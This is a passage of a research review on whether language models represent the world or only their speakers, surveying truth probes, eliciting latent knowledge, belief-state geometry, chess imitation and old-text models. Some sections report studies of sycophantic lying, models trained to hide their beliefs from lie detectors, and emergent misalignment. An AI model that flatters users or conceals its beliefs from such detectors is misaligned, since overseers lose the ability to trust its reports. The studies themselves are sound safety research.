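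For claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about, this mixture matters more than the choice between a map and word statistics. The claim is too strong if it means that the model gets no information about the world, since even a static embedding carries information about where places are. (Whether carrying information is enough to count as representing something is a separate question.) But this information comes from writers and is only as good as what they wrote. One of the earlier studies that Gurnee and Tegmark cite found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark took their own world coordinates from a database extracted from Wikipedia. Their data doesn't distinguish where a city is from where people say it is, so the probe can't separate the two.

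Barenholtz proposes testing models on places whose location differs from what their names and associated words would suggest. The Falkland Islands, which have British institutions and English place names but lie in the South Atlantic, would be a good example. If a model placed such islands correctly while static word vectors placed them too close to Britain, the model would have done more than sort places by shared vocabulary, though it could still have learned their location from text that states it.

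## Do truth probes find what is true or what people take to be true?

People are usually right about where a city is, so maps can't easily separate a world model from a speaker model. Statements that people get wrong can separate the two, so they are the most direct test of claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about. To predict what people will write about goldfish, a model has to represent what they say, but it needs to represent whether they are right only if that helps it predict some writer, such as a biologist.

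### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors. A probe fitted to human-written labels could inherit those errors too. Their method, contrast-consistent search, therefore uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

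The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then turns the activations into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The researchers adjust the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

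[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to everything, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

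Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

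The model's activations seem to contain the right answer while its output is wrong. However, Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Most of the datasets also asked about a text in the prompt, for example whether a film review was positive. In those cases the text implied the right answer, and finding it required no knowledge of the world beyond the text.

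### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these consistency requirements. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Suppose a probe gives x⁺ a 1 and x⁻ a 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

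They tried almost exactly this, adding "Banana" to the end of a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the probes learned to tell which word was there, and accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to 50%.

A second experiment is closer to Sutton's critique. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers for each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about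 companies but still did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe in the experiment with the stated opinions may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. But they have good reason to expect the general problem to persist, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Popular belief is also consistent, since people who accept a statement mostly reject its negation. Contrast-consistent search therefore has no principled way to prefer what is true to what most people think.

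### Directions fitted to labelled statements

Labels stop the probe from settling on an arbitrary property, but it can still learn one that correlates with truth only in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by rebuilding an earlier team's labelled probes for a Llama model and testing them on negated statements. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training data. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. Contrast-consistent search reached 50% to 57% in their tests, mostly by detecting whether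 a sentence contained a negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the problem with simpler statements and a simpler probe. Their main datasets follow fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and "x is larger than y" for numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They added versions with "not" and versions that join two statements with "and" or "or". They ran the statements through Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the closing full stop, where earlier tests had suggested the model stores information about the whole sentence.

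The probe needs no fitting procedure. If μ⁺ is the average of the activations for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the probe's estimate for a new statement with activations x, measured from the overall average, is σ(θᵀx). (θᵀx is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.) For example, suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first activation would matter. The overall average would be (2, 1). A statement at (2.5, 4) would lie at (0.5, 3) from it, giving a sum of 1 and an estimate of about 0.73.

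In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. The two subjects share almost no words, so the probes must rely on something more general than vocabulary.

The direction also affected what the models wrote. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two Spanish statements marked TRUE or FALSE and asked it to mark a third. They added the truth direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model marked a false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. A direction computed from statements about cities, including negated ones, scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones in the 13-billion-weight model. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, scored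 only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two directions classified statements with similar accuracy. These are strong results, but they don't show that the model uses the direction when it is just continuing a text, because the prompt asked for a verdict.

### True statements and probable text

True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe could score well by detecting probable text. Negated statements separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although the resulting sentence is false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations.

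As a control, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to ordinary passages that ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were also probable, but worse than chance where true statements tended to be improbable. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than probability. The interventions separate the two less cleanly, because the direction for probable text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset.

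The control rules out the simplest kind of speaker model, one that represents only which words tend to follow others, but not a model of what people believe, since hardly anyone believes that Paris is not in France. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed".

### How far truth directions generalise

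Marks and Tegmark's results partly explain the failures on negated statements. In the early layers of the 13-billion-weight model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations in the opposite one. The two directions lined up only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from the fourth layer, but from there to the tenth they got negated facts almost exactly backwards. The problem went away in the middle layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, however, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed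 layers near the end of their model.

Truth directions also seem to depend on the kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama 3.3, probes fitted to any one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe fitted to all the datasets did well on every one, so some general direction exists, but researchers may not find it by fitting a probe to one type of statement.

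### The translator and the human simulator

The difficulty with common belief is older than these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that its picture still looked normal. To predict that picture, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

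The report distinguishes two things the reporter might learn. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

The designers have to train the reporter on cases where people can be sure of the answer. In these cases, what a person would conclude is what actually happened, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. Adding more examples of this kind doesn't help. Wrong labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes and training penalises the translator for not doing so.

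A truth probe is a simple reporter. If a researcher fits one to a thousand statements such as "Sevastopol is in Ukraine", a direction for truth and a direction for popular belief can both classify all of them correctly. If some common misconceptions were labelled true, the direction for popular belief would fit the labels better. Levinstein and Herrmann found a possible example in the data they used, which labelled the claim that humans have five senses as true.

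The researcher could include some misconceptions with correct labels, such as the one about goldfish. That would penalise a probe that followed popular belief, but not one that followed expert opinion, because experts supplied the labels and nobody can correctly label the statements that experts also get wrong.

The distinction is also harder to apply to language models. In the vault example, the predictor has to represent the theft because the theft affects what the camera will show. A language model is trained to predict what people wrote, and if everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, it would not need to represent the truth to predict their text. A probe might then be a perfect translator and still report only popular belief, because the model represented nothing else.

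### Models trained to make mistakes

One way around the problem of labels is to create a speaker whose mistakes are known. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In one dataset, the models were trained to answer that Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere whenever it lies east of Greenwich, so Bob would put Sydney in the north. In another, Bob accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high.

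The researchers fitted probes only to prompts containing Alice, where the model's answer was the correct one, and then tested them on prompts containing Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's answers, but probes in the middle layers mostly gave the correct ones. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) between a probe that followed Bob and one that followed the truth. When the researchers fitted the probes only to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method closed 75% of the gap. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the probe that followed Bob and 0.87 for the one that followed the truth. Probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

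Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap in the harder test. When the researchers fitted it to everyone's questions at once, as its inventors intended, the figure fell to 15%.

These models evidently represent the correct answer separately from what a particular speaker would say. That counts against a strong version of claim (a), on which a model represents only speakers' answers. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the same models to give correct answers for Alice, so training favored computing those answers. Bob was also alone in his errors. Nobody else puts Sydney in the northern hemisphere, and the pretraining text presumably places it in the south. The probes could therefore have recovered the consensus rather than the truth.

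### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) drew more natural disagreements from history. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they had Llama 3.3 play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and others on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They fitted linear probes to Marks and Tegmark's statements and scaled their outputs so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

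Training the model on 300 answers in a character's voice made it identify itself as that character 98% of the time, but raised the probe's average score for errors the character would have accepted by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. More thorough character training raised the score for the errors by 0.12. So the model could speak as Darwin while the probe's scores stayed closer to modern science.

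The character's opinions did affect the probe's scores slightly. When the researchers merely told the model whom to play, false statements that the character would have accepted scored higher than ones he would have rejected, for all 15 characters. The figure of 0.43 is also surprisingly high, since it implies that the old errors averaged about 0.38 before the training, well above other false statements. The probe might be responding partly to what many people once wrote, or these errors might just be less blatant than "The city of Baghdad is in China", the kind of falsehood used to fit the probe.

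Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing truth against consensus, but it uses a past consensus. Modern writers agree that there is no aether, so a probe for what people now believe would have given much the same results. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

Other kinds of training and conversation can move a probe's reading even though the facts stay the same. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which further training makes a model broadly malicious. In the Llama version, the probe's readings for false statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, moved 28% of the way towards the true end of the scale. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted to a small Qwen model's first answers and then left unchanged. After the user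 replied, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes nearer to creating a false consensus. It applied truth probes to models that researchers had trained further on invented facts. On multiple-choice questions, the probes strongly favoured the invented facts. However, they also gave those facts high scores in a model without the extra training, so the paper warns that the probes may generalise poorly to some formats. If the result holds up, it suggests that a truth direction follows the text a model has learned from even when that text is false, though a person who had read only the same text would be misled too.

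Several of these papers treat the probe's reading as the model's belief rather than as the truth. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes fitted to true and false statements helped to predict whether a model would take back an answer, but their readings didn't always match whether the answer was correct. Probes are not very reliable even as measures of belief. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 13 models that it had trained to contradict the beliefs expressed in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. The institute concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

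### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions mostly about common misconceptions, is the obvious candidate for a direct test. *HalluLens* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that the false answers appear frequently in training data and that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original study. One would expect this of systems that imitate speakers, but the finding concerns the models' answers, not their activations.

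Farquhar and colleagues tried unsupervised probes on these questions. Accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt but improved when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it also described a fictional professor following them. The researchers argue that a probe for truth or knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. Alternatively, the instructions may describe a careful speaker, and the activations may have changed to match that description.

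A good score on TruthfulQA can be misleading, because a classifier can pick out the true answers by their style. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that a classifier scored 0.731 at distinguishing true answers from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing, but it relied on the true answers being longer and more hedged than the misconceptions. Two other methods, one based on how similar an answer is to the question and the other on whether one text implies another, scored 0.365 and 0.311, so they tended to rank the misconceptions above the true answers.

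Other studies leave out the cases that matter here. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts, after discarding every question that the model normally answered wrongly. This made sense for testing whether a probe can recover information that the model demonstrably has, but it also removed any question on which the model had learned a popular error.

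None of these studies separates truth from present-day consensus on facts that people get wrong. A study that did so would fit a direction to uncontroversial statements, then check whether it scores misconceptions or their corrections, written in the same style, as more true. It would use only misconceptions that the model predicts people will repeat.

If the direction favoured the misconception, the result would not show whether the model represents only what people say or represents truth separately and is wrong about goldfish. If the direction favoured the correction, that would be good evidence that the model represents more than the majority opinion. It would not show that the model had gone beyond all its sources, because by the time a claim is called a misconception, somebody has usually published the correction.

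## Can a model that learns only from speakers represent more than they say or know?

A text usually contains more information than its sentences state. If a story says that a chest holds only a key and that you then pick up the key, a reader can infer that the chest is empty. A model might also combine many people's reports and become more reliable than any one of those people, or infer a fact that none of them knew. This bears on claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about.

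### States that a story implies

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of the states that a text implies in BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text. One set of texts listed the contents of beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Another came from a text adventure game with rooms, chests and keys. They trained the models a little further on these texts, froze the weights and fitted linear probes to recover the final state from the models' activations. In both models, the first half of the network processes the whole text at once, so its activations for the opening description of a beaker can reflect later changes to that beaker.

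The probe on T5 gave the correct final contents of a beaker 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for probes on an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right at once in only 14.3% of cases, though the baselines almost never did. In the adventure game, it recovered the complete state 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an untrained network.

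Replacing activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers wrote pairs of texts with the same opening description, one of which ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the first text's activations, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding ones from the other text. Neither text empties both beakers, but the combined activations should represent both as empty, and the model should then avoid instructions that use either. With the combined activations, 75.4% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets.

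More recent work suggests that large models don't keep a running record of such states. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used short texts about objects in seven boxes, with steps such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and a final unfinished sentence, "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes on the model CodeLlama predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only once the text specifies which box to describe.

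It also uses a shortcut for removals. When the text says to remove an object, the model marks the object itself as removed, whichever box it was in. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail when a text puts a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out 84% of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 49% of the time. Cancelling the mark brought the hat back in about 60% of these failures. So the models do represent something that the text only implies, but they do it partly through a shortcut that can fail when the text says to remove an object from a box it isn't in.

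### What a perfect predictor needs to keep

There is a general limit on what next-token prediction requires. A perfect predictor has to distinguish two histories, h and h′, only if they give different probabilities to some later text. It can treat them alike if

P(later text | h) = P(later text | h′)

for every possible continuation. Training therefore gives a model no reason to represent a fact that makes no difference to what anyone will write.

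"Later text" here means everything that follows, because a difference that doesn't affect the next token can still affect a later one, as with the counter on a line of five positions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees 1 and then 0 could be at either of two points in the pattern, one followed by a 0 and the other by a 1.

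The reader's probabilities for the possible hidden states are her belief state, the same idea that Kamel and colleagues applied to poker. If η is the belief state and x is the new token, the updated belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

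Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources whose hidden states they knew. One source had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear function of the network's activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the same method put every point near the centre, so the pattern did not come from the fitting procedure. A second source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) but matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31).

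This is good evidence that next-token training can produce beliefs about hidden states that the tokens never name. But the sources had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token, and the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the networks used the beliefs. They also point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same stream of tokens. A network trained on the stream therefore gets no evidence that favours the real mechanism over the others.

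### Independent reports and rumours

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight, and several observers report which face it shows. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. After two reports of heads, the probability that the coin shows heads is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

The probability that a third observer will report heads is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89. As in the poker example, a model that predicts the reports as well as possible must represent something equivalent to the 0.988. Its only input is the observers' reports, but it is more reliable about the coin than any one of them.

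Now suppose that only one observer looked at the coin and the others repeat his report. After two reports of heads, the third is certain to be heads, but the probability that the coin shows heads is still only 0.9. Once the model has read one report, the coin makes no difference to the rest of the text, so a perfect predictor can ignore it. A probe trained to identify the coin's true face would still be right 90% of the time, because it could detect the report instead. It would be wrong on every toss where the observer was wrong, and only those tosses would show a researcher that it was tracking the report rather than the coin.

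Independent reports also add information that copies do not. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. One report of the result supplies about 0.53 bits of information, and two independent reports supply about 0.74. A thousand copies of one report still supply about 0.53.

Most real text is somewhere between these cases. If a thousand websites copied the three-second figure for goldfish memory from one another, a model can learn a lot from the repetition about what the next website will say, but almost nothing about goldfish. But if a goldfish keeper writes that the fish gather at the glass before feeding time, that sentence depends on what the fish remember. Representing the goldfish as well as the rumour can help a model predict text like this. The truth probes in the last section can't easily show whether a model has done so.

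### Playing better than the players

The coin suggests that a model can be better than every speaker it learned from if their errors are different enough to cancel out. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess by training networks to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, leaving out all games by players rated above a limit. The networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500.

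They did so only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. At temperature τ, the researchers raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose that weak players in some position choose the good move 40% of the time and three different blunders 20% of the time each. A network that copies these probabilities plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the share rises to 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. Near zero, the network almost always plays the good move, because it is the players' most common choice.

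Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this set-up, a perfect imitator can't beat the best player at a temperature of 1, because its results are then the average of all the players' results. Lowering the temperature lets it beat the best player only if the most popular move is good enough, often enough. Most of the benefit in their experiments came from a few positions, presumably ones where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning.

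The network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play above that rating. The researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in its training games. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. They conclude that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

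So outplaying every demonstrator is weaker evidence against claim (a) than it seems. The network needs a representation of the board to play legally, as Karvonen's experiments indicate, but it outplays the demonstrators by combining their choices. Favoring the most common choice also makes shared errors more frequent. If most people who write about goldfish repeat the three-second figure, a model at a low temperature will give it even more often than they do.

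### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could infer a fact that its training documents imply only when taken together. They further trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and further distances narrow its location to a point.

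The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any of the distances. Across five hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also often choose a food eaten in the city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. The original model failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt. This suggests that the inference took place during the extra training, not when the model answered the question.

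Another experiment resembles the coin example. Each training document gave the result of a single toss of a biased coin, and the researchers later asked the models about the bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time requires at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence, so no single document could reveal the bias. The probabilities the models gave to the two options identified the coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

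These results count against the idea that a language model can only repeat or rephrase what somebody has said. But they depended on favourable conditions. The models already had a lot of information about Paris, the training data included about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, and those statements were accurate apart from some noise the researchers added to the distances. The method was also unreliable with more complicated hidden structure. When the training data mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly.

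Another problem with ordinary text is that some sources are wrong. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a follow-up on inferences across training documents, describes two earlier studies in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. The training data included later evidence that agreed with one source and contradicted the other. According to the paper, the models inferred which source was reliable because this best explained the evidence. A model that can do this would not have to count every report equally, but it needs some text that reflects the facts. If every later document repeated the unreliable source, the same inference would favour that source.

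### Formal limits on learning from text

A model that reads pairs of inputs and outputs cannot determine which function produced them, because infinitely many functions fit any finite list. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about meaning, for a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. In a programming language, this is like reading a line that asserts 2 + 6 equals 8. Real text is a worse source because writers make mistakes and don't answer a learner's questions.

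Their first result is that the learner can reproduce all the equality relations in a language if each expression keeps the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's meaning. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

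The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a short program checks whether n is less than a hidden number M, which differs between languages. M may also be infinite, in which case the program always returns "True". Suppose the learner tests n = 5, 80 and 2,000 and gets "True" each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 2,001. However many values the learner tests, some finite M fits all the results, so no general method can determine what the program means in every language of the family.

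The theorem is less damaging to language models than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to perform perfectly in every context, however large n is. If n has an upper limit, the learner can quickly find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. A learner who could run the programs but not look up M would be no better off, since each run would return the same "True" or "False" as the answer to a question. The difficulty is in drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many, and acting in the world doesn't remove it. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

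*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) fits the coin example better. It allows approximate success and examines how much information the text carries about what a speaker meant. On this account, a text-only model can do well where wording and meaning are closely linked, which may explain the successes other researchers have reported. Like Merrill and colleagues, the paper concludes that text lacks grounding, a connection to something outside language.

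### Models trained only on old text

None of these experiments tests whether a model could discover something that nobody knew when its training text was written. Summarising Sutton's position, Patel suggests that a language model trained on all the data up to 1900 probably couldn't come up with relativity. Researchers can't test this by asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1900, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, says that a model trained only on old text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress".

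Several groups have now built such models. An early one, described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), learned from books published between 1880 and 1914. It reproduced the style of the period better than a modern model did, but its text was less coherent. The best known is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, a question they credit to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They don't answer it, and talkie can't be used to test it because its training text includes material from after 1915.

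They did measure talkie's loss, which is higher for text the model finds less probable, on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same kind of rise in several old-text models, including their own, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed fairly flat. The rise confirms that the old models lack later knowledge, but it is hard to read as a measure of forecasting, because descriptions of later events also contain newer words. Talkie's forecasts were unimpressive when it was questioned directly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads and said a second world war was unlikely.

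Talkie did better with Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few example programs, it could write some correct ones, but all were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that it grasped the idea of an inverse function, though a single edit is weak evidence.

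Luo and colleagues tested GPT-1900, a model with the cut-off in Patel's example. It has 3.3 billion weights and learned from text from before 1900. It got 36.7% of a set of easy science questions right, where guessing would give about 25%. Talkie scored 55.8%, and a modern model with four billion weights scored 77.4%. Some of the questions assume later knowledge, but a model this weak would fail to discover relativity even if other language models could. It is weak partly because its training text was transcribed from scanned pages, which introduced many errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Leaks of later information into the training text are also a problem, since talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

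Patel's prediction has not yet been tested. Models' recent mathematical discoveries, even those checked by computer, don't settle it, because developers usually train such models on checkable results as well as text.

Models trained on old text could also improve on the Darwin experiment in the last section, which could not separate truth from modern consensus about the aether. In text from before 1900, the consensus about the aether differs from the truth. A truth probe on a model trained only on that text would probably classify the aether's existence as true, as most physicists did in 1899. But the text would not be entirely one-sided, because it would include reports of the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether and found nothing.

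## Are these representations about the world or only about text?

Suppose a truth probe on a model trained only on text from before 1900 classified the aether's existence as true. One could say the model was wrong about space, or that it was right about what physicists wrote. Which description is correct depends on what the model's internal states are about, and a high probe score doesn't settle that. Philosophers have long argued over what makes one thing represent another, and several have applied their theories to language models.

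### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intention a speaker uses it to communicate. For example, e might be "Open the window!" and i the speaker's wish about an actual window. Understanding e means recovering i. A system that learns only to predict text is trained on many expressions but never on the intentions paired with them.

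In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It may manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that, but it couldn't recognize a coconut. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail to give a useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they tried a similar request on it.

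Present chatbots would handle the bear example much better, so the argument has held up poorly as a prediction about conversation. But most chatbots have had further training on human feedback, and Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They also concede that a learner could get part of what it needs from code on the internet if it could interpret unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Ordinary text arguably contains something similar, such as a recipe followed by comments from people who tried it.

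The octopus argument is about meaning, whereas Sutton's is about testing and control. If the octopus had labelled photographs of everything on the islands, it could pick out a coconut, which would meet a good part of Bender and Koller's objection. The photographs would not satisfy Sutton, because the octopus still wouldn't learn from what happened after A took its advice. Conversely, a robot that learned to catch fish by trial and error would satisfy Sutton without using any language. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing a speaker's intention with ground truth, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. A system that recovered every speaker's intention perfectly could therefore still be only a model of speakers.

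### When a match counts as representation

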